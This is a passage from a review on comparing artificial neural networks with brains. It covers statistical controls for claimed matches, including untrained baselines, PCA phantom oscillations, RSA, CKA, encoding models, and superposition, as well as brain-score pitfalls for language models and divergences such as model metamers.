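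Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied their procedure to GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received high scores for their descriptions. But stability also depends on how long researchers train the autoencoder, so a low figure may partly reflect a short training run. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) applies a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9 and reports that the overlap between runs rose with training, reaching about 20% after 200 million samples of activity.

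Unstable dictionaries, whose features change from one training run to the next, increase the chance of an accidental match with a brain. A researcher who trains several and searches them all for features that resemble place cells has more candidates than any one dictionary contains. Checking whether a feature reappears in other dictionaries before comparing it with a neuron would remove many of the weaker candidates.

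### Tuned units in untrained networks

Networks with random weights can also contain units that meet neuroscientists' usual standards for a tuned neuron. In *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues (2021) showed pictures of dots to an untrained AlexNet and found units that responded most to a particular number of dots and less to larger or smaller numbers, much like neurons in animals. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Seungdae Baek and colleagues (2021) found units that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects, as well as units selective for some other kinds of object.

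Some units can appear selective for number by chance. One late layer of AlexNet has 43,264 units. If none of them had any relation to number and researchers tested each at a 1% significance threshold, about 430 would still pass.

Random weights can also produce genuine, repeatable tuning. Suppose one unit's activation equals the number of dots, n, while another's is zero up to four dots and n − 4 beyond that. A unit in the next layer that happens to have weights of 1 and −2 for these two will output

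n for up to four dots, and 8 − n for four to eight dots

The unit's response is 2 for two dots, 4 for four, 2 for six and 0 for eight, so it is tuned to four. Among thousands of units with random weights, some will have a combination of weights that produces this kind of tuning. Kim's group similarly attributed the tuning in their networks to combinations of units whose responses rise or fall steadily with number.

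Both groups saw their results as a possible explanation of how young animals could have number-tuned neurons before they learn anything. If so, the units in random networks would be the interesting finding rather than a sign of a faulty method. The description of each unit is true either way. However, finding number-tuned cells in both a trained network and a brain is poor evidence that they learned the same solution, and almost no evidence that a task requires that solution.

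A fair control compares how many units are tuned, and how strongly, in trained and untrained networks, as Pospisil and colleagues did for V4-like tuning in AlexNet.

A receptive field can look carefully designed and still be partly random. Pandey, Pachitariu and colleagues (2022), in *Structured random receptive fields enable informative sensory encodings*, modelled each neuron's weights w as

w = ΦΛz

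where z is a list of independent random numbers, the columns of Φ are patterns, and Λ sets how much each pattern can contribute. If every pattern contributes equally, the result looks like static. By favouring certain patterns, the researchers obtained random weights that resembled the receptive fields of V1 neurons in mice and monkeys. The same approach worked for sensors on insects' wings.

Pandey and colleagues built networks with fixed weights of this kind and trained only the output. These networks needed fewer examples to learn artificial tasks than networks with unstructured random weights. The useful structure is in the distribution the weights are drawn from, and the details of any one neuron can be accidental. A likeness between a neuron and a unit may therefore mean only that both have smooth, localized weights. To test whether it means more, researchers could compare the neuron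 with many equally smooth random samples.

### Oscillations that are not in the data

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both use principal component analysis to reduce the activity of many units to a few patterns that account for most of its variation. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn showed that these patterns can look like oscillations even when nothing in the data oscillates. This happens when signals change smoothly, or when similar signals occur at slightly different times.

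Consider six neurons recorded at six moments, and treat the last moment as next to the first to keep the arithmetic simple. Each neuron is active once. Its activity is 2 at its own moment, 1 just before and after, and 0 otherwise:

- Neuron 1: 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1
- Neuron 2: 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0
- Neuron 3: 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0

The other three continue the sequence. Because they are all shifted copies, the covariance between two moments depends only on how far apart they are. The components of such data are always sines and cosines, as Pandey and colleagues also show for smooth random signals. After subtracting the average, the variation along a wave with k cycles is

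(2 + 2 cos 60°k)²

This is 9 for one cycle, 1 for two cycles and 0 for three. There are two waves with one cycle (a sine and a cosine), two with two cycles and one with three, so the total is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 20. The strongest two components are

- 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5
- 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87, −0.87

Together they account for 90% of the variation, and they trace a circle when plotted against each other. Each neuron became active once and then fell silent, but someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the neurons were oscillating. Without the loop in time, the waves would be less regular but would still appear.

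The same analysis can produce similar curves from a brain and a network simply because activity in both changes smoothly. The curve for character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku could arise this way, because activity that varies smoothly with the count tends to give wavy components whatever the model uses it for. The interventions on the count avoid this problem. For brain recordings, a simple control is to generate signals that are as smooth as the real ones but do not oscillate, and analyse them in the same way.

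### Testing tools on systems people understand

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard tools of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely. Their *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) describes experiments on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, as it ran three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that stopped only one of the games. But a transistor is a switch in a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and one game may happen to depend on that circuit when another does not. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from this result that the chip contained transistors for *Donkey Kong*.

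Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity appeared tuned to the brightness of a pixel on the screen. Reducing the activity to a few patterns recovered some real signals, including the chip's clock. But none of the analyses produced anything like an engineer's account of how the chip processes information.

Disabling components can mislead researchers even in a tiny system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two components, A and B, that each copy an input of 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either component is 1. Setting either component to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. A researcher looking for the smallest circuit that reproduces the output could therefore report A alone or B alone, and both reports would pass the same test. Setting either component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which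 shows that each component does affect it.

One objection to Jonas and Kording is that tools made for brains need not work on a microprocessor. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that artificial networks make a better test. Their units combine many inputs roughly as neurons do, and training gives the networks abilities that nobody designed by hand. Researchers can also record every unit and change any connection.

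Lindsay considers it an advantage, when testing a tool, that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, because researchers who know the right answer may steer an analysis towards it. She proposes using the tool to form a hypothesis about the network, then running a new experiment derived from that hypothesis. If the prediction fails, the tool has produced a plausible but false explanation.

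Lindsay reviews several results that cast doubt on familiar tools. In artificial networks, how sharply a unit was tuned was a poor guide to its importance, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Another common method compares systems by which stimuli they treat as similar. In recurrent networks, its results were sensitive to details unrelated to the networks' function. Analyzing how the networks' activity changed over time gave more consistent results.

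Researchers need positive controls, in which they know that what they are looking for is present, as well as null controls, because a method that never found anything would pass every null control. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) included a positive control in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of algorithms that search a language model for the circuit behind a particular ability. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but connections found with rare words also helped the models copy common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the performance.

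Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their procedure could detect a real difference by training small models to follow two rules. The models learned to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six models, direct tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the procedure correctly found different circuits. The result for copying therefore probably does not mean that the procedure misses all differences, although it could have missed very small ones. The copying result also implies that a mismatch between one extracted circuit and the wiring of a brain might depend on which of several equivalent circuits the algorithm had returned.

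### When feature visualization misleads

Feature visualization has its own weakness, because the images it produces are unlike the network's normal inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave networks extra parts that responded differently to synthesized images and to photographs. Visualizations of a unit then showed an arbitrary picture, while the networks handled ordinary photographs as before. They also found that unaltered networks process the two kinds of image differently through most of their layers, so the problem extends to those networks too.

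Hu and colleagues cite this work as a reason to treat the choice of measurement as part of the evidence for any interpretation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes studies that found a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Some of these maps still looked plausible after researchers randomized the network's weights.

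The case for InceptionV1's curve detectors and the mouse study both rely on more than synthesized images. The faint perpendicular lines that unit 379 seems to share with a V4 neuron have much less support, since nobody has shown that the responses of the unit or the neuron depend on them.

### Controls for a match between a brain and a network

A claimed match should survive the following checks:

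1. Researchers repeat the entire comparison with untrained copies of the network, including the search for the best unit. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) does this for four image networks with several random starts each. Overall, the advantage of trained networks in matching brain responses was larger than the variation between starts. As Parra points out, such copies show what training adds to the architecture, and do not show what chance alone would produce. That requires shuffled data.
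2. They apply the neuroscientists' analysis to simulated recordings that are as smooth and noisy as the real ones but lack the motif. The mouse study's simulated simple and complex cells served this purpose.
3. If the feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, they check that it reappears in other training runs and that a random dictionary of the same size does not match the brain equally well.
4. They show that the method detects the motif in a network built to contain it. Otherwise, its absence from the random copies means nothing.
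5. They decide what will count as a match before they look, and report how many units and cell types they searched.
6. They use the proposed description to predict the effect of an intervention they have not yet tried, in the network and, where possible, in the animal. Random tuning can pass a test of what a unit responds to, but is much less likely to predict what happens further along when someone changes the unit's activity.

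## Comparing whole populations of units

In most published comparisons between brains and networks, researchers calculate one number for how well a whole layer agrees with recordings from a brain area, as Raugel and colleagues did, rather than matching single units with single neurons. A high score is evidence that the two systems respond to stimuli in related ways, but it is much weaker evidence about particular features.

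### Two measures of resemblance

Encoding models, the regressions that Raugel and colleagues used, treat each neuron separately. Let X be a table with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit in a layer, and let y be one neuron's responses to the same stimuli. Researchers look for the weights w that make this quantity smallest:

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The left-hand term is the prediction error. The right-hand term penalizes large weights, which helps stop the regression from fitting noise when a layer has more units than there are stimuli. Setting λ = 0 removes this penalty. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to stimuli left out of the fit.

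Representational similarity analysis (RSA) involves no prediction. Researchers measure how far apart a system's responses are for every pair of stimuli, do the same for the other system, and correlate the two lists of distances. A close relative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the tables of responses directly:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Y holds the responses of all the recorded neurons, and researchers first subtract each column's average from X and Y.

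Suppose a network has two units, A for curves and B for fur, and a brain area has two neurons, P and Q. They respond to four pictures as follows. (Units U and V belong to a second network, described below.)

| Picture | A | B | P | Q | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Carpet | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Curled-up cat | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

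P always responds at three quarters of A's level and Q at four thirds of B's, so a linear encoding model would score a perfect 1. The distances agree less well. Coin–carpet and cat–wall are 5 in both systems, but coin–cat and carpet–wall are 3 in the network and 4 in the brain, while coin–wall and carpet–cat are 4 in the network and 3 in the brain. The correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.5, while CKA is 0.85. Both systems have the same two features, but RSA and CKA also depend on how strongly each system represents them.

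According to *Representation Biases*, networks tend to represent some features more strongly than others because of their complexity or how common they are in the training data. A similarity score may therefore mostly reflect the strong features. The score also depends on the choice of stimuli. If everything furry in a set of pictures is also brown, a system that detects fur and one that detects brown will produce similar distances.

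### Why the scores cannot single out a feature

Now rotate the network's activity, so that its units become mixtures of the old ones:

U = 0.8A + 0.6B
V = −0.6A + 0.8B

Neither unit is specific to curves or to fur. But rotation doesn't change any of the six distances, so RSA and CKA give the same scores as before. The encoding model also fits as well as before, because 0.6U − 0.45V equals 3, 0, 3 and 0 for the four pictures, which are exactly the responses of P. The regression can therefore use a network with no curve-specific unit to predict a neuron that responds only to curves.

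The same is true of any number of units. If R is a rotation, then RRᵀ is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged, and so

(XR)(Rᵀw) = Xw

If weights w worked before the rotation, Rᵀw works equally well after it. An unregularized fit can undo not only rotation but any mixing of the units that loses no information. The usual penalty on squared weights does not distinguish rotated networks, because rotation leaves the sum of the squares unchanged (0.75² = 0.6² + 0.45²). A penalty on absolute weights would favour the original units, because the absolute weights sum to 0.75 before rotation and 1.05 after it.

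If two interpretability researchers disagree about which features of a network are real, a perfect encoding score doesn't favor either claim. It supports only the weaker claim that the layer contains enough information to predict the neuron's response.

### Testing the scores on networks with known designs

Researchers often use these scores to rank networks as models of the brain. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether the best score goes to the right model by replacing the brain with an artificial network of known design. The six candidate models were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. The network standing in for the brain usually had the same design as one of the candidates but different random starting weights, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each of its layers. The test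 was much easier than a comparison with a real brain, because there was no noise and the right answer was always among the candidates.

With 3,200 pictures of synthetic objects, the encoding model gave the correct design the highest median score at most layers, but a different design scored highest at several layers of three of the targets. One of these targets was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. At some of its layers, CORnet-S, the recurrent candidate, scored highest, so a researcher who trusted the score would have concluded that the target was recurrent. CKA always ranked the correct design first, but some of the others scored nearly as high.

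Han and colleagues then asked whether the scores could at least identify a network's broad type. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. The two types' scores overlapped considerably. With CKA, the difference between them was not statistically significant at seven layers of a convolutional target, ResNet34, and seven layers of a transformer target. Images that were more natural than pictures of texture and noise made the correct design easier to identify. For CKA, including every unit in the target also helped.

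The same researchers scored many networks against recordings from macaques. Networks with very different designs scored almost the same in every visual area except V1, with standard deviations across networks of 0.016 to 0.023 in the other three areas. AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Nobody believes that a monkey's visual cortex resembles AlexNet as closely as another AlexNet does, so there may be little room left for a better model to score higher.

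The experiment shows that a good score is poor evidence about the mechanism that computes the features. It doesn't show that the networks' features differ from the brain's. A convolutional network and a transformer could both detect curves, for example, and might get similar scores for that reason.

Some other tests have been more encouraging. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) cites work by Schütt and colleagues showing that a version of RSA without adjustable weights correctly distinguished cortical areas, even with realistic amounts of data. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a test of an automated search on a simulated zebrafish with known circuitry. The search found models that predicted ordinary test data extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli. Giving it information about the fish's structure helped it recover the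 mechanism.

A stricter comparison uses the relationships between brain areas. The responses of one area resemble those of some areas more than others, and a good model of that area should reproduce this pattern. *Only Brains Align with Brains* reports that these patterns are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them. Models with nearly equal scores for a single area differed sharply on this test.

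### Convergence after correcting for chance

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh and colleagues, proposes that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared whole populations of units by scoring how closely the models matched in which items they represented as similar. The scores were higher for larger and better models.

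Part of that trend is a statistical effect of model size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that CKA is above zero even for two unrelated sets of activity, and that this baseline rises with the number of units relative to the number of stimuli. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so deeper models get higher scores by chance.

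To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures relative to the captions many times and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the result is negative. A score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. They also used a measure of shared neighbours, which finds the ten items nearest to each item in each model and calculates what fraction are the same. About 1% (10/1,023) would match by chance, however wide the models are. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. They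 conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this contrast mixes two differences: counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, the researchers found the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the items, then counted how many links the two models had in common. After the same correction for chance, this measure also generally rose with the models' ability.

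They then required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, by giving each link a weight of

exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ now sets how strict the comparison is. As the comparison became stricter, the scores fell and the trend flattened, both locally and globally. Some of these settings are very demanding. With lengths that differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 but only 0.00007 when τ is 0.01, and You and colleagues went as low as 0.0001. It is hardly surprising that separately trained models do not agree that exactly. The more useful result is that the agreement on which items belong together is not limited to close neighbours.

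Two models can also place the same inputs near each other without sharing features such as the units for fur and for dogs' bodies described in *Zoom In*. Correcting for chance does not solve this problem.

### What brain scores for language models measure

In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted all the variation in one set of brain scans that any model could be expected to predict. They also found that models that were better at predicting the next word predicted brain activity better, and even models with random weights did surprisingly well. Many people took this as evidence that the brain and language models process language in similar ways. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the 2021 study's three datasets to see what the models were predicting.

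The 2021 study had a major problem in how it chose its test data. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences during brain scans. The study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so the regression often learned from one sentence and then predicted the response to the next one in the same passage. Brain activity at nearby moments is similar for many reasons unrelated to language. To measure the effect, the researchers built a baseline that used no information about the words. It gave similar codes to neighbouring sentences in a passage and unrelated codes to different passages. With the random split, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did.

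When the researchers kept whole passages out of the training data, a baseline like this could not predict anything, and GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero. The best-scoring layers also shifted from the early and late ones to the middle ones.

With this better split, two simple variables explained the success of the untrained models: the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. They accounted for 98.4% of what an untrained GPT2-XL predicted in one experiment and for all of it in another. Even random weights preserve this information. The activation function makes the average output of some units positive, so when researchers add up the activity over a sentence, longer sentences have larger totals. The model also adds a code for each token's position, which gives sentences at the same place in a passage similar activations.

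To do the same for the trained model, Feghhi and colleagues measured the share of its predictions that simpler variables could replace:

share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

where R² is the fraction of the variation in brain activity that a regression predicts, using both kinds of predictor, only the simple variables, or only the language model. If these fractions are 0.036, 0.030 and 0.032, the share is about 81%. The researchers added variables in order of complexity and got these average shares in the two experiments:

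| Simple variables | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence position and length | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus a fixed code for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus codes for different senses of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

A fixed code for "mouse" is the same whether the word means the animal or the computer device, so most of what GPT2-XL could predict in these scans required almost no processing of words in context. GPT2-XL alone predicted only 3% to 4% of the variation because the recordings were noisy and the dataset was small.

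A longer version of the analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), extended the comparison to more than 40 models. Under the better split, the link between brain scores and next-word prediction was no longer statistically significant among models that process words in context. Simple variables such as the position and number of words accounted for more than 80% of GPT2-XL's predictions of brain activity in the electrode dataset, and nearly 100% in the dataset of people listening to stories.

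Some of the resemblance remains, as models that process words in context still scored higher than fixed word codes in all three datasets. Adding GPT2-XL to the simple variables significantly improved the predictions at about 3.4% of the locations in the scans and 4.7% of the electrodes, but nowhere in the recordings from the stories. A word's position may also partly reflect the construction of meaning, because in the electrode dataset, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence as its meaning builds up.

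Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets, which contain little data per person and may put large models at a disadvantage. Of 28 studies they reviewed that used other datasets, only one had split its data at random. Studies with longer and more engaging stories have often found that better next-word predictors also predict the brain better. But the criticism affects Hosseini and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that 100 million words of training were enough for a high brain score. They split their data at random, and under such a split the wordless baseline does about as well as a fully trained GPT2-XL.

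Later work suggests the resemblance is widespread but hard to interpret. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither how improbable the models rated each word nor how much each layer compressed its information explained which layers predicted brain activity best. *Back to the Feature* proposes examining which dimensions of a model's activity produce these predictions, which would bring such studies closer to the questions interpretability researchers ask.

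### Dimensions that many networks share

Features that many networks share should be better candidates for a match with the brain than features peculiar to one design or training run. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this with hundreds of thousands of dimensions of activity from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. They measured how widely the networks shared each dimension and how similar it was to brain activity in scans of people looking at natural images. The most widely shared dimensions were also the most similar to the brain activity.

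*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports that, among 162 vision models, those with more universal dimensions also predicted recordings from a late visual area in macaques more accurately, with a correlation of 0.74. This suggests that a dimension that recurs in many networks is more likely to recur in a brain, which supports universality. But the correlation could have other causes, such as better training that improves both universality and prediction.

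For language, Hadidi and colleagues suspect that different models predict brain activity from much the same features, since all the types they tested scored about equally well. They note that Hosseini and colleagues made a similar claim in a separate study, but that study also split its data randomly.

Chen and Bonner also found that reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity score with the brain. Ten dimensions are too few to represent InceptionV1's curve detectors and all its other features separately, so someone could remove or misdescribe most of a network's features without changing a score like this much.

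### Matching units one to one

To test whether individual units correspond, researchers can pair each unit in one system with a unit in the other and average the correlations within pairs. For two systems with N units each, the score is

(1/N) max Σᵢ r(i, π(i))

where π is a way of pairing the units, r is the correlation between two units' responses, and "max" means that researchers use the best pairing. A version called soft matching lets a unit divide its match among several partners, so it also works when the systems differ in size.

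In the example with four pictures, A pairs with P and B with Q, and the score is 1. After the rotation, the best pairs are U with P, at 0.87, and V with Q, at 0.71, so the score drops to 0.79. Encoding models and RSA gave the original and the rotated network identical scores. If a match between a brain and a network gets worse when researchers rotate one of them, the two systems share information and also divide it among their units in similar ways.

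In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) looked for such shared axes in recordings from several brain systems and in networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. Measures of shared axes also distinguished models with similar standard scores. The artificial networks were given no information about which categories matter to people, so their axes did not come from human interests.

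One likely reason is that many artificial units have a threshold at zero, which makes a network depend on its particular axes. If unit V in the example has such a threshold, the coin's −2.4 becomes 0. The coin and the cat then differ only in U, at 3.2 and 5, and no weighted sum of U and V can reproduce neuron P, which responds equally to both pictures and not at all to the wall. The rotation loses information only when the threshold is applied after it. Yamins and Nayebi's proof about matching units relies on the same kind of threshold.

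In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether some axes are better for a task than others. They trained 180 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories, while pushing one layer's activity either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. At every layer they tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. This fits the idea that certain axes make the task easier. But they measured alignment with soft matching, which depends on the information in the population as well as on its axes, so networks pushed away from a good reference may have lost useful information as well as useful axes.

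Shared axes are the best evidence from population comparisons that single units and neurons are worth describing, because they make it less likely that unit 379's tuning is one arbitrary choice among countless equivalent ones. They do not show that "curves" is the right description of that tuning, since two systems can share an axis that can't be described simply. Gurnee and colleagues also found that not all units correspond when they compared copies of a language model.

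### Features that superposition hides

Matching units has the opposite weakness from encoding models, because it can miss features that really are shared. With superposition, two networks may combine the same features differently in their units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the score. If each unit in one network represents a single feature and each unit in another mixes n features equally, the best correlation between two units is

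1/√n

assuming the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With three features per unit, it is 0.58. If one network combines features 1 and 2 in a unit and another combines features 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5, although both networks may represent all three features perfectly well.

The researchers checked this in small networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units, training two networks of each size from different starting weights. They compared units between the two networks by which features each unit combined, and nearly all the units had a best match below 0.5. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the autoencoders' features instead. Soft-matching scores rose sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 units but fell in those with 8, possibly because networks that small had stored different features to begin with.

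Next, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of full-sized image classifiers. Using autoencoder features raised the match between two vision transformers at both layers tested. It also raised the match between two copies of ResNet50 at a late layer, but not at a middle one. Features in the middle layer may have been less mixed, so that the autoencoder's errors outweighed its benefit.

One study compared networks with brains using scans of four people who had each seen 10,000 photographs three times. It predicted activity in late visual areas from either a network's units or the features of its autoencoder. For one person, the autoencoder features improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer, and the other three people's results were very similar. A regression can undo a rotation, but it cannot always separate features that share too few units. The autoencoder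 can separate them because it applies a threshold and relies on most features being absent at any moment.

Other population measures have the same problem. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) derives formulas for how superposition lowers scores from RSA, CKA and linear regression. If the matrix A turns features into unit activity, the scores depend on

G = AᵀA

whose entries measure how much the directions of each pair of features overlap. Two networks with identical features but different overlaps can therefore look dissimilar, so a low score is weak evidence that a brain and a network have different features.

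The improvement with autoencoders is encouraging for interpretability because their features predicted brain activity better than the original units did, even though researchers trained them without brain data. But this is evidence about an autoencoder's features as a group. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder might have constructed a useful new description of the images instead of recovering features the network already had. An autoencoder's individual features can also change between training runs. Each measurement in a brain scan combines the activity of many neurons, so better predictions do not tie any feature to a particular neuron. Matching the network's features to the brain's would require a reliable autoencoder for the brain too, and Longon and colleagues consider existing scans too limited to train one.

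## Where brains and networks differ

A brain and a network can share features despite a low similarity score, but in some cases researchers have shown more directly that the two differ. Such differences are evidence against universality, but only weak evidence about whether a description of the network is correct. For example, the CLIP unit for the television series *Friends* would still fire for Jennifer Aniston even if a search of every human brain found no matching cell.

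Weak universality allows particular features to vary, so it could be consistent with many such differences. They are harder to reconcile with strong universality, at least when the systems learned similar tasks from similar data in similar ways.

### Images that only the network recognizes

Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look or sound the same to a person, such as a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for networks. They recorded the activations f(x) that a photograph x produced at one stage of a network. Then they took an image of random noise, x′, and adjusted its pixels step by step to shrink the distance

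‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

while the network's weights stayed fixed. Every later stage receives only the output of this one, so the later activations and the network's final answer match too.

Suppose one stage of a network adds the brightness of two neighbouring pixels and passes on only the total. Pixels of 4 and 0 then give the same result as pixels of 2 and 2, so later stages cannot distinguish the two pairs. If people can tell them apart and care about the difference, the network discards something that human vision keeps.

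Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random photographs' activations match each other, and only if the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from the early stages of most networks were fully recognizable, but recognition declined from stage to stage and was close to guessing at the last ones, where many of the images looked like noise. The decline occurred in all ten standard vision networks they tested, and in networks trained without labels. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people chose the word they heard from 793 options.

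Four of the first five vision networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th and 11th on a benchmark for predicting neural responses. A network can predict these responses well and still do badly on the metamer test. Suppose a neuron's response is twice the brightness of the first pixel in the example. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually almost equal, so the researcher tests pairs such as 2 and 2, or 3 and 3. The network's total and the neuron's response are both 4 for the first pair and 6 for the second, so an encoding model scores a perfect 1. Pixels of 4 and 0 are a metamer of the first pair because the network's total is still 4, but the neuron's response is 8. Metamers can separate properties that nearly always occur together in natural stimuli. Across 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues found no statistically significant link between brain scores and how recognizable the metamers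 were.

Other networks usually failed to recognize the late metamers too. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, the metamers that were hard for people to recognize were largely the same ones that were hard for other networks. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, which is evidence against universality even among artificial systems. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to cause errors, made the metamers easier for both people and other networks to recognize, though still harder than photographs.

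Metamers also show that some descriptions of units are incomplete. A late unit that fires for a photograph of a dog fires about equally for the photograph's metamer, which may look like static. The description "detects dogs" leaves out this response, even if it holds for every photograph anyone has tried. The best-supported matches with brains, such as Gabor filters and curve detectors, are in early layers, where metamers tend to stay recognizable.

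Feather and colleagues point out that failing the test doesn't show that the brain lacks a network's features. For example, there is considerable evidence that people use certain average statistics of sounds, yet people can't recognize speech in metamers that match only those statistics. Individual people may also differ in what they ignore. Nobody can check this by making metamers for a human brain, but the success of adversarial training suggests that such differences are not inevitable.

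### Better classifiers, worse models of the cortex

Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late stage of the primate visual pathway, respond to complex things such as faces. In the years after AlexNet, networks that classified photographs more accurately also tended to predict IT neurons more accurately. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed. They tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had looked at photographs from many positions, which let the researchers map which parts excited each neuron. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet generally predicted the neurons less well. One network that classified 84.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly predicted the neurons no better than one that classified 74.3% correctly.

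In a highly accurate network, the units that best fitted the neurons responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things associated with faces. The researchers then trained six networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts of a picture from those people had marked as important. These networks predicted the neurons' responses significantly better than any of the others, so the training seems to matter more than the architecture.

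The recordings covered only 14 photographs per monkey and came from regions chosen for their response to faces, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that predictions of IT responses on a public benchmark improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half the variation, then declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a different measure, which compares how strongly two systems favor one category over another for each image. Across 43 networks, similarity on this measure had a correlation of −0.70 with ImageNet accuracy.

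This doesn't necessarily contradict the contravariance principle, which predicts closer resemblance on harder tasks, because a higher ImageNet score doesn't show that a network has solved a harder version of the animal's task. The network can gain accuracy by exploiting backgrounds or watermarks, which doesn't help a monkey recognize anything. Networks can also become more like one another, as Gröger and colleagues found for vision and language models, without becoming more like a brain.

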